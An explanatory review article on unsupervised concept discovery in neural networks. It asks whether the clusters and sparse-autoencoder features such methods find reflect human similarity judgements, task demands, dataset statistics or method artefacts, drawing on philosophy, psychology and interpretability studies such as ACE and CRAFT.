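# Whose notion of semantic similarity unsupervised concept discovery recovers

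## How a method without labels decides what is similar

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of techniques for finding which distinctions an artificial neural network makes internally. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. These numbers are called the network's activations for that input, or its "embedding" or "representation". In a large language model, a network that learns to predict text, a single layer produces thousands of unlabeled numbers for every word or word fragment.

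To look for concepts, an analyst collects a network's activations for many inputs and runs an algorithm that finds groups of inputs with similar activations, or directions along which the activations vary. The search is called unsupervised because nobody tells the algorithm beforehand which groups to find. The analyst then examines each group. If one consists almost entirely of wheels, for example, the analyst reports that the network has a concept of wheels. This method can find distinctions that nobody thought to test for. But every grouping depends on some notion of similarity, which the analyst has not specified. It might be the notion people use, one that suits the network's task, one already present in the data before any learning, or one built into the algorithm.

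### Clustering and dictionary learning

The simplest clustering algorithm in common use is k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. These steps reduce the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the total of the squared distances between the points and the centres of their clusters. Different starting centres can lead to different final clusters, so analysts usually run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest total.

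Because k-means puts each input into exactly one cluster, it copes badly with a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle. Dictionary learning lets an input belong to several groups at once. It describes each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions, the dictionary. For language models the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one while the larger one stays frozen. In the set-up that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, the SAE takes an activation h and computes from it a much longer list z, from which it rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original. A common form is

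z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Vz + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c so as to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the size of each entry of z, so most entries end up at zero for any given input. The analyst sets λ, and a larger λ means fewer non-zero entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of V is its direction in activation space.

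Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires only unlabelled activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early papers to apply the method to language models, presents this as an advantage. The features are named after training. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, distinguishes features from concepts. It defines a concept as something a natural-language description picks out, and calls a feature interpretable if its values follow the presence or absence of one such concept. Training produces features, and someone has to establish separately whether they match concepts.

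### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. He supported this by counting the properties that things share. Suppose that two things are similar to the degree that they share properties, and that any class of things counts as a property. Then in a world of n things, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar. For example, in a world containing only a whale, a salmon, a bat and a robin, the whale and the robin belong together to four classes (the two alone, the two with the salmon, the two with the bat, and all four), and so does every other pair.

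The importance of a property changes with the person and the occasion, so counting only the important properties still doesn't give a single answer about which things are similar. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in, a spectator may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and owner, so each would sort the same bags differently.

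*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) proposes a psychological model in which each object is a set of features. The similarity of a to b is a weighted sum that adds the features they share and subtracts those that only a has and those that only b has, with a separate weight for each of the three. Similarity need not be symmetric, because the two subtracted terms can have different weights. Tversky's subjects judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. No distance between two activations can reproduce this asymmetry, because a distance is the same in both directions.

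The weights can also depend on which other items are being compared. When Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary if the third option was Poland. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that changing the third option changes how people group the countries, and that the features behind the new grouping then weigh more.

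That explanation has held up less well than the model. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan. The groupings did shift with the fourth item, often by tens of percentage points. The choices of the most similar country also shifted, though much less than in 1977. But Norway may draw choices away from Sweden without anyone changing their mind about Sweden and Hungary (in Tversky's figures Norway drew 26%, so the two Nordic countries together kept 40%). When Evers and Lakens had people rank all three options, which removes this problem, the pooled effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Grouping therefore depends heavily on which other items are present, more than the judged similarity of two items does. This dependence is still a problem for concept discovery, because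 it produces groupings.

### Four animals, two answers

The same four animals show how a respect in which things are similar can enter an algorithm without being stated. Each animal can be coded by two numbers, the first for whether it lives in water and the second for whether it is a mammal: whale (1,1), salmon (1,0), bat (0,1), robin (0,0). When k-means is run with two clusters, grouping whale with salmon and bat with robin ties with grouping whale with bat and salmon with robin, because both give a within-cluster sum of squares of 1.

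If someone recorded habitat on a scale from 0 to 2, the first number would double. Whale with salmon would still score 1, but whale with bat would score 4, so k-means would sort the animals by habitat. Doubling the second number instead swaps the scores, so k-means groups the whale with the bat and sorts by biological class. The animals are the same in both cases, and only the units differ. In a real network, the units are the relative sizes of thousands of activations, which few analysts would think of as a judgement about what matters.

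One standard way to measure how much the two versions differ is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distance between every pair of items in each version and correlates the two lists. With habitat doubled, the distances are 1 for whale–salmon and bat–robin, 2 for whale–bat and salmon–robin, and √5 for whale–robin and salmon–bat. With class doubled, the 1s and 2s swap and the √5s stay the same. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, is 0.5. A reader might well call that moderate agreement, even though the two clusterings have no pair in common.

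Adjusted mutual information compares the clusterings themselves. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much an item's cluster in one version reveals about its cluster in the other. Here that is zero, because an animal in the whale's cluster in the first version is equally likely to be in either cluster in the second. The adjustment subtracts the value expected by chance and rescales the result, so that identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Two random pairings of four animals coincide one time in three, so the chance value is ⅓ bit out of a possible 1, and the adjusted score is (0 − ⅓)/(1 − ⅓) = −0.5. The same two codings score 0.5 on RSA because it also counts agreement on pairs that are far apart in both versions, while adjusted mutual information depends only on which animals share a cluster.

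### Why more data does not settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, even unlimited data does not single out the right description. They studied disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position or the lighting. For any two or more statistically independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors, each of which depends on all the old ones, while the data look exactly the same. A representation that separates the old factors scrambles the new ones, and vice versa, and the data alone give an algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

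If the size and brightness of an object in a set of pictures vary independently, each following the same bell curve, then their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are also independent and follow that same curve. Either pair therefore describes the pictures equally well. People find size and brightness natural, but the pictures contain no evidence of that preference.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method with the right built-in assumptions can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven data sets. In a short follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they reported that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the results. Settings and random seeds mattered more, and a lucky run with bad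 settings could easily beat an unlucky one with the best settings. They also found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that only a few concepts are active in each input. They also assume that activations are a fixed linear mixture of concepts, as *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) spells out. These assumptions narrow the set of possible solutions. In classical dictionary learning, they can be enough to determine a unique solution if the dictionary meets further conditions, such as having no two directions that are too similar. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions.

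Variants of the method also suit concepts of different shapes. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), an SAE with the ReLU function above suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while the TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, suits concepts that differ in angle. Either may miss a concept of another shape. Researchers can check for this in synthetic data, where they wrote the true dictionary themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) observes that a real language model has no agreed list of true features to check against.

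### Three candidate answers, and a fourth possibility

To support the claim that the groups such a method produces follow human concepts, researchers need people to sort or compare the same items. The groups should then match people's groupings about as well as people match one another, which is never perfectly. A plausible name for a group is much weaker evidence. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a network that had learned to classify scenes and contained a unit responding to aeroplanes, which helps it recognise airfields and hangars. The unit may detect aeroplanes, or it may detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars. The images that activate it fit both descriptions, and a person chose the name "aeroplane". To tell which it detects, someone has to supply images of shiny, barred tubes that are not aeroplanes, and Räz recommends synthetic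 data sets for this sort of reason.

The groups might instead be task-relevant abstractions, which put together inputs that call for the same output, action or value. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A model can group the two together and still make every stopping decision correctly. The mistake affects its decisions only when the rules change, for example when an emergency permits driving through a red light but not into a pedestrian. This answer would be supported by groups that cut across human categories but match the required output, and that change when the same kind of network learns a different task from the same inputs.

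A third candidate is dataset statistics. Regularities such as word frequency, or which things tend to appear together, could produce the groups without any training. This can be tested with a null model, a deliberately uninformative baseline. If the same groups appear in raw pixels, in word counts or in a network with random weights, training did not create them. Statistics can also limit what can be recovered from a trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a method that only reconstructs activations cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. For example, if every saddle in a collection of photographs is on a horse, the method may well return "saddle" and "horse" as one concept.

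The remaining possibility is that the grouping is a method artefact, produced by the analyst's own choices. The grouping of the four animals is purely an artefact of this kind, since no network was involved. To check for one, an analyst can hold the network and the data fixed, vary the distance measure, the number of clusters or the random seed, and see whether the groups stay the same.

The same group can fit several notions of similarity. People tell cats from dogs, classifiers are scored on telling them apart, and images of the two may also differ in simple statistics. Finding a cluster of cats is therefore weak evidence of which notion produced it. Cases where the notions predict different groups are more informative.

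### Spotting the intruder

To compare a method's results with people's judgments, many studies use the intruder test, which comes from research on topic models. A topic model is an older unsupervised method that reads a collection of documents and returns "topics", lists of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Users assumed the topics were meaningful and scored models by how well they predicted unseen text. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption by showing people a topic's most probable words plus one word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asking which did not belong. If the topic is coherent, the intruder is easy to spot. In "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", most people would quickly pick "casualties". Surprisingly, models with a better statistical fit could have topics that made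 less sense to people.

The test applies directly to activations. People see several inputs from a cluster and one from outside it, and try to pick out the outsider. Success shows that people can find some way in which the cluster's inputs are similar, but it may not be the similarity the network uses. Both animal clusterings would pass if extended a little, since people would easily pick out the robin among whale, salmon, squid and crab, and the salmon among whale, bat, horse and dog.

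Human judgements are slow and cost money, so the field soon replaced them with automatic coherence scores, which are higher when a topic's words occur near one another in a large reference text more often than expected from their frequencies. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined forty papers on newer, neural topic models and found systematic human evaluation in none. They then compared three models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. One neural model had clearly the best automatic score. People were somewhat better at finding intruders in its topics, but they preferred a classical model when rating topics directly. Even for the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between models had no corresponding difference in human judgements.

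One topic contained the words "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks". Only 23% of people found the intruder among six words, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The topic reflects the newspaper's property listings and follows the corpus statistics very well, but it hardly matches the crowdworkers' sense of which words go together. Hoyle and colleagues concluded that evaluators must first ask who the relevant readers are.

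In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) chose ten philosophy undergraduates to judge topics from 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. Automatic coherence scores disagreed sharply with the students' accuracy at spotting intruders. Of six kinds of model, Top2Vec had the best coherence and the worst accuracy, 69%, while BERTopic had the second-worst coherence and the best accuracy, 90%. Confidence intervals for individual models were wide. Accuracy also fell slightly when the intruder was close in meaning to the topic, but correcting for this did not change the order of the six models.

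Five of the ten students looked for intruders, and the other five judged whether eight words came from one topic or two. Top2Vec came first on the second task. Average agreement between annotators was similar, at 80% for intruders and 77% for mixtures, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several annotators, was 0.69 for intruders and 0.27 for mixtures. Kappa is (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the observed rate at which pairs of annotators agree and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two people guessing at random will agree half the time when choosing between "one" and "two", but only a fifth of the time when choosing among five words.

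## How far people agree with one another about similarity

People disagree about the similarity of ordinary things as well as about machine-made topics. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured this disagreement for common words such as "finch" and "seal". They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. Half judged animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and half judged ten American politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each participant was given one target and saw all 36 pairs that the other nine items can form. For each pair, they chose the item more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants answered every question twice and also guessed how many people in a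 hundred would agree with them.

In Marti and colleagues' study, people repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 33% must therefore be on some other scale, which the paper does not define. This means the 50% can't be compared directly with the 88%, and Marti and colleagues can't be quite right that it shows two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) reviews older experiments that also found middling agreement on such tasks, from 0.44 to 0.66.

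### Separating variants from noise

Moderate agreement could mean that everyone shares one concept of a seal and answers a little carelessly, or that several concepts exist and people hold them consistently. To distinguish these possibilities, Marti and colleagues used a clustering model called a Chinese restaurant process, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance. The model treats people as customers who enter a restaurant one at a time and sit at tables, each of which stands for one variant of the concept. When n people are seated, the next joins a table of x people with probability x/(n + θ) and starts a new table with probability θ/(n + θ). Marti and colleagues set θ to 1, so the ninetieth person has a one-in-ninety chance of starting a new table.

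This rule only sets an initial preference for few tables, which the participants' answers can override. For each of the 36 questions, people at the same table share one probability of choosing the first option. The model assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, α) distribution with α = 0.16. Two people at one table then agree with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 2α) = 0.88, the rate at which participants agreed with themselves. The model therefore treats people as sharing a concept if they agree with each other about as often as each agrees with themselves.

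Two people at separate tables would agree half the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds that they share a table by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.8, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.12/0.5, or about 0.24. If the odds start even, they are more likely than not to share a table when they agree on at least 26 of the 36 questions. For the whole sample, a computer repeatedly removes one person and reseats them at random, favouring large tables and tables where people gave similar answers, until the arrangement settles.

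With about ninety people per concept, the model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Some clusters were tiny, so the chance that two random people are in the same cluster is more informative. That chance ranged from 14% to 70% across animals and from 13% to 33% across politicians.

To estimate how many variants exist beyond the sample, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. Its basic form is

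S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂),

where S_obs is the number of clusters found, n the number of people, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers of clusters with exactly one and exactly two members. Many one-person clusters suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. If ninety people form ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the formula adds about four unseen clusters. A refined version, which also uses clusters of three and four, gave between 5 and 50 variants per word. The paper's summary is at least ten to thirty for common nouns.

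The upper figures deserve little weight. The model assumes the same level of noise for everyone, and the researchers excluded nobody, so an inattentive participant whose answers match no one else's can end up in a cluster alone. The formula squares the number of these one-person clusters, so they can greatly inflate the estimate. The evidence for several variants of a concept is also weaker for animals than the original analysis suggests. Marti and colleagues put the probability of a single shared concept near zero for every word. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used the same data and the same kind of model, but puts the probability of more than one concept at 0.69 for politicians and only 0.43 for animals.

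### Different concepts or different readings of the question

The model separates momentary slips from stable differences, but a stable difference may come from how someone understood the question, which left open how to compare the animals. For the penguin, the other nine animals are five birds and four sea animals, so 20 of the 36 pairs set a bird against a sea animal. In all 20, someone who compares by biological class picks the bird, and someone who compares by habitat picks the sea animal. The model treats the 36 answers as separate pieces of evidence, so it counts a single decision about what to compare 20 times. Because these two people agree on at most 16 questions, the model will tend to put them in different groups, although both may know exactly the same things about penguins.

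A second experiment partly meets this objection. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or politicians. Another 1,000 people then each judged two animals or two politicians, answering yes or no to whether each of 105 of those adjectives applied. A question such as "Is a seal slippery?" specifies the respect in which animals are being compared. The number of clusters was still similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that this disagreement could come from different ideas of grace. A cleaner test would keep the items fixed and vary the instruction. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used such a design with 190 objects, collecting separate judgments of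 how similar they were in appearance, in function and in where people would find them.

The choice of items also affects agreement. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) used fifteen tools and fifteen reptiles and amphibians, and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that human concepts are robust across languages, cultures and tasks. Belgian students had listed the items' features in Dutch, 18 American online workers chose which of two items was more similar to a third, and ten more rated the similarity of pairs. Distances derived from one task accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in those from another.

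Much of this agreement may come from how different tools are from reptiles. In about 52% of random triplets, exactly one of the two options belongs to the target's own category. If people agreed on all of those and chose at random on the rest, two people would agree 76% of the time, close to the observed 75%. The ten animals include no two groups that different, and Marti and colleagues expect that more items, especially borderline ones, would reveal more variants.

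Participants had little sense of how much others differed. They expected about two thirds of people to agree with them, even for answers that almost nobody else gave, and their estimates rose only when actual agreement passed about 80%. Kabbach and Herbelot argue that speakers can communicate as long as their concepts don't conflict, even if they don't match, so ordinary conversation may seldom correct these misjudgments. An analyst who finds a network's cluster natural may likewise overestimate how many people would have made the same group.

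### Languages and cultures

Similarity judgements are hard to collect in dozens of languages, so most large comparisons infer similarity from text. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia. For each meaning, they found the word's nearest neighbours in one language, translated them into another, and correlated the word's similarities to those neighbours across the two languages. They then did the same in the other direction and averaged the results.

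Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, at 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. For comparison, English words from two collections of text averaged 0.53. Languages of culturally similar societies aligned better, even after the researchers controlled for geography and shared ancestry.

Later studies found that meanings vary across languages, but their results differ on which meanings vary most. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues had found no significant link between variation and concreteness. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. Sociocultural meanings, a group that includes numerals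 and colours, corresponded more closely across languages than meanings concerning nature and motion. Both correspondences were weak, with correlations of about 0.13 and 0.08 respectively in one of the two language models they used.

Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so differences between two Wikipedias can lower alignment even if their readers would group things the same way. Thompson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between their measure and people's ratings of how closely 201 Dutch and English translations match. Wang and colleagues predict a match with human judgement but did not test it on people. Using this evidence as a standard for judging networks is also partly circular, because the evidence itself relies on embeddings to infer how people group things.

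Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from an online game with players in 236 countries and territories. They clustered the sketches of each concept and found a median of two recurring forms. Similarities between countries' sketches matched cultural similarities from the World Values Survey 32% more closely than similarities based on word embeddings did. However, the two forms of "fish" were fish facing left and fish facing right, so different forms don't always reflect different concepts. Players also had only 20 seconds to draw something that a neural network would recognise, and 41% of the sketches came from the United States.

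### One hundred images, 343 concepts

The studies described so far gave participants the concepts. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (Eschner, Kramml and colleagues, 2026), participants found their own, which is closer to what an unsupervised algorithm does. Twenty university staff and students worked with 100 computer-generated photographs of people, one for each of 100 common American occupations. They looked for similarities and differences beyond the occupations themselves. They could arrange the images on a large touch table, and they wrote down concepts on a laptop.

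After two coders merged equivalent labels and split compound ones, 343 concepts remained. About 60% came from only one of the twenty participants, and none came from all of them. The most common were "male", from 15 people, and "female", from 14. Only 24 concepts came from five or more participants. These counts show which distinctions people volunteer, but people may still accept distinctions that others volunteered. For example, someone who never thought of "open hands" as a concept can still see which people in the photographs have open hands.

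Eschner and colleagues then looked for the same concepts in the features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Crowd workers recorded which images showed which concepts. The researchers reduced CLIP's 512 numbers for each image to a position on a flat map, using an algorithm that keeps neighbouring images together where possible, and measured whether the images showing a concept lay apart from the others. Only 32 of the 343 concepts passed this test. "Doctor's office" was the most clearly separated, and most of the other clear ones also concerned work, such as "chef's jacket" and "safety vest".

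The other 311 concepts may still be present in CLIP's features. A flat map that separates hospitals from kitchens has little room left to separate men from women, or people with glasses from people without. The participants' tables had the same limitation, and the median participant separated five concepts there. A method that searches for directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, could find distinctions that a flat map does not show.

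### What it takes to match people

To test whether a network groups things as people do, researchers usually average many people's judgements. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026), in *Food, mammals, & countries*, collected similarity ratings for 80 items in each of those three domains, with deliberately vague instructions. The averages were very reliable, at 0.97 for mammals, 0.94 for foods and 0.87 for countries, so a new sample of similar people should give nearly the same averages. Individuals matched the average of the others much less well, with mean correlations of 0.77, 0.69 and 0.54 respectively. These figures exclude anyone whose correlation with the average fell below 0.25, including 98 people in the countries study. Some of the shortfall is noise in individual ratings, but averaging enough people gives a stable result even if they disagree.

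The average may also describe a view that nobody holds. If half the participants compare animals by class and half by habitat, an ostrich and a seal can be equally similar to a penguin on average, although every participant thinks one of them is much closer. How far an average misleads depends on how people differ. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, modelled about 20,000 people's judgements from ten public data sets. For faces, the model only had to let people weight shared dimensions differently. For artworks, which people rated for appeal instead of similarity, 28% of raters differed from the average in whether they preferred abstract or figurative works. That share was much smaller when a different group rated the same works.

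A majority vote also hides disagreement. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) scores language models against the majority of at least 17 raters and leaves out ties, so a nine-to-eight split counts as much as a unanimous answer. Large collections such as the THINGS database likewise pool many individuals into one standard. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) gives the database's total as 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. Simulated people are no substitute for measuring the variation, since Murthy and colleagues used ten small open language models to imitate populations of individuals and none produced as much variety as real people.

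Researchers compare a method's score with a human ceiling because it makes little sense to ask a method to match people better than they match one another. That ceiling depends on the comparison. Suppose 70% of people give the same answer to a two-way question. Two random people then agree 58% of the time, but a method that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time and with the majority vote every time. It can therefore score higher than a typical person without having more human concepts than people do. A fairer test leaves out one person at a time and scores both that person and the method against everyone else. To count as human by this standard, the method must do about as well as the people left out.

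## Image-segment clusters from an ImageNet classifier

Researchers can test whether a network groups images as people do by having people sort the same images and comparing the results. Studies of image classifiers have usually used a quicker test, showing people the finished groups and checking whether they make sense. Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim (2019), in *Automating interpretability*, introduced an early method of this kind, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), which later studies often use for comparison. They ran ACE on 100 randomly chosen classes from Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

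### From photographs to clusters

ACE handles one class at a time. For police vans, it takes 50 photographs from the training set and divides each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The algorithm it uses for this joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The largest segments may show a whole side of a van, while the smallest may show a wheel or a few letters. ACE then enlarges each segment to the size of a full photograph, fills the space around it with grey, passes it through the network and records the activations at one late layer.

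Next, k-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and discards the rest as outliers. It also drops clusters that are very small or that come from only a few photographs. Cutting up 50 photographs three times gives roughly 7,000 segments, including some duplicates, and ACE keeps at most 1,000 of them. So anyone who later judges a cluster sees only its most typical members.

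The last step ranks the clusters by their importance to the classifier, using an earlier method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV needs example images of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, which a person originally had to supply. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the examples from those of random images, and takes the direction v that runs at right angles to the boundary, towards the examples. For each photograph x of the class, it then calculates

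S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the photograph's activations at the chosen layer and h is the part of the network that turns those activations into a score for the class. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which S(x) is positive, so a score of 0.91 means that the step would help for 91% of them. It ignores how large the effect is. To reject accidental results, TCAV repeats the procedure with different random images and compares the scores with those it gets when random images also replace the concept. ACE uses its own clusters as the examples.

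### Where a notion of similarity enters

In ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues use the trained classifier in place of a person to judge which image segments are perceptually similar. They cite research in which distances between a network's activations predicted people's similarity judgements well. But the people in that research mostly judged which of two distorted versions of a small image patch was closer to the original, which is different from judging whether a van's wheel belongs with other wheels or with the headlight beside it. ACE therefore assumes that the classifier's notion of similarity is close to a human one, and its clusters can't confirm this by themselves.

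Other steps add assumptions. The segmentation algorithm doesn't use the network, so it may split a two-coloured object before the network processes it. Enlarging the segments removes most information about size. Ghorbani and colleagues mention two car windows that ended up in one cluster although one was twice as big as the other, but the enlargement had already made them about the same size. Because ACE compares segments of police vans only with one another, it can't show whether the network also groups their wheels with the wheels of buses, or with something people would find an absurd match.

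The number of clusters, k, is another choice. In one case, ACE returned three clusters of sea surface (wavy, calm and shiny) with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes the three or whether someone should merge them. Running ACE again with 15 or 40 clusters would help show how much of the division comes from k.

A few clusters made little sense to Ghorbani and colleagues, who suggest that the method may have failed there, or that the segments are similar to the network but not to people. They report that no such cluster was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. A coherence check can't distinguish these two explanations, so an analyst who discards incoherent clusters as errors may also discard the best evidence of a non-human notion of similarity.

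### Jerseys, and a van that resembles a dog

To test whether the high-scoring clusters matter to the classifier, Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from photographs or added them back one at a time. Adding back only the top five restored most of the classifier's accuracy. Some important clusters are ones a person might have chosen, such as the lettering on police vans, while the asphalt under the vans hardly mattered. But for the European gallinule, a water bird, the grass in the background scored 0.73 and parts of the bird only 0.46. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training photographs they inspected.

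A jersey is an ordinary human category, so people recognise this cluster at once. Its importance comes from the task and the data, because a jersey is an excellent clue to the label in these photographs. The cluster therefore fits a human notion of similarity, a task-based one and one based on the statistics of the photographs. To separate these notions, researchers could train the same network on photographs in which jerseys are equally common in other sports. If jerseys then no longer formed a cluster, the task was responsible for the original one. They could also run ACE on a network with random weights to see whether bright cloth with numbers on it forms a cluster without training. Ghorbani and colleagues did neither, and their tests of importance show only which clusters the network's decisions depend on.

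Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, searched the same classifier for directions along which the activations vary a lot and which affect the output. The direction they found for police vans responded to tyres and police markings, but also to the chests of dogs, which few people would group with vans. They then clustered the images that most strongly activated this direction, which separated the van markings from the dog fur, and treated the two as distinct concepts. Whether the same activations group vans with dogs therefore depends on whether the analyst looks for directions or clusters. The researchers added the clustering step to obtain concepts with a single clear meaning, so some of the coherence that people later saw was a goal of the method.

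### Intruders from the same class

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an intruder test like the one for topic models. Each question showed six images, one of which didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters and fifteen used concepts from a hand-labelled image collection. People found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% for guessing. Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that the discovered concepts are as coherent as hand-labelled ones, but nearly everyone scored close to full marks on both, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference.

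The significance of the result depends on where the intruders came from, which Ghorbani and colleagues don't specify. Suppose a cluster contains van wheels. If the intruder is a patch of zebra, people can find it by noticing that everything else comes from a vehicle. They would do almost as well with five random pieces of van, so their success would mostly reflect the class label, which the researchers used to select the photographs. If the intruder is a van window, people have to notice that the other segments are wheels.

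*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) used the harder version. Its method cuts rectangular crops from photographs that the classifier assigns to one class, then approximates the table A of their activations by a product UWᵀ with no negative entries in U or W. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U records how strongly one crop expresses each concept, so a crop can belong to several. For "chain saw", the concepts appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. The 37 laypeople succeeded 61% of the time, and the 36 machine-learning experts 70%.

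Guessing would be right 20% of the time here. After subtracting the guessing rate and rescaling so that perfect performance equals 1, the scores are about 0.51 and 0.63 for CRAFT and 0.99 for ACE. The choice of intruder may not explain the whole gap. CRAFT also finds its concepts differently, and a rectangular crop of a saw blade may well include part of the tree trunk, which makes a tree-trunk intruder hard to spot. A clean comparison would use the same clusters with both kinds of intruder. Graziani and colleagues drew each intruder from a different concept but did not specify whether that concept belonged to the same class. Their 30 participants, who had to pick the intruder out of five images, were right 88% of the time.

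CRAFT also shows how the choice of layer affects coherence. Fel and colleagues point out that a classifier has to pull the images of each class together by its final layer, so different things that call for the same label tend to merge there. To separate what this grouping by task had merged, they used an earlier layer to split the crops that expressed a concept most strongly into sub-concepts. Success at finding intruders rose to 67% for non-experts and 75% for experts, though only the increase for non-experts was statistically significant. About three quarters of the time, participants also thought that a crop fitted better in the sub-concept than in the larger concept. This is weaker evidence, because a smaller and more uniform group will usually look like a better fit.

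### Naming a group and accepting a name

People can spot an intruder without being able to say what the other images share. So Ghorbani and colleagues also showed participants four segments from a cluster and four random segments from the same class, asked which set was more meaningful, and had them describe it in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. If exactly 56% of people give a cluster the same name, two people picked at random agree about 31% of the time when the others all give different names, and about 51% of the time when the others all give the same second name. Agreement on names was therefore modest, even though almost everyone could find the intruders in these clusters.

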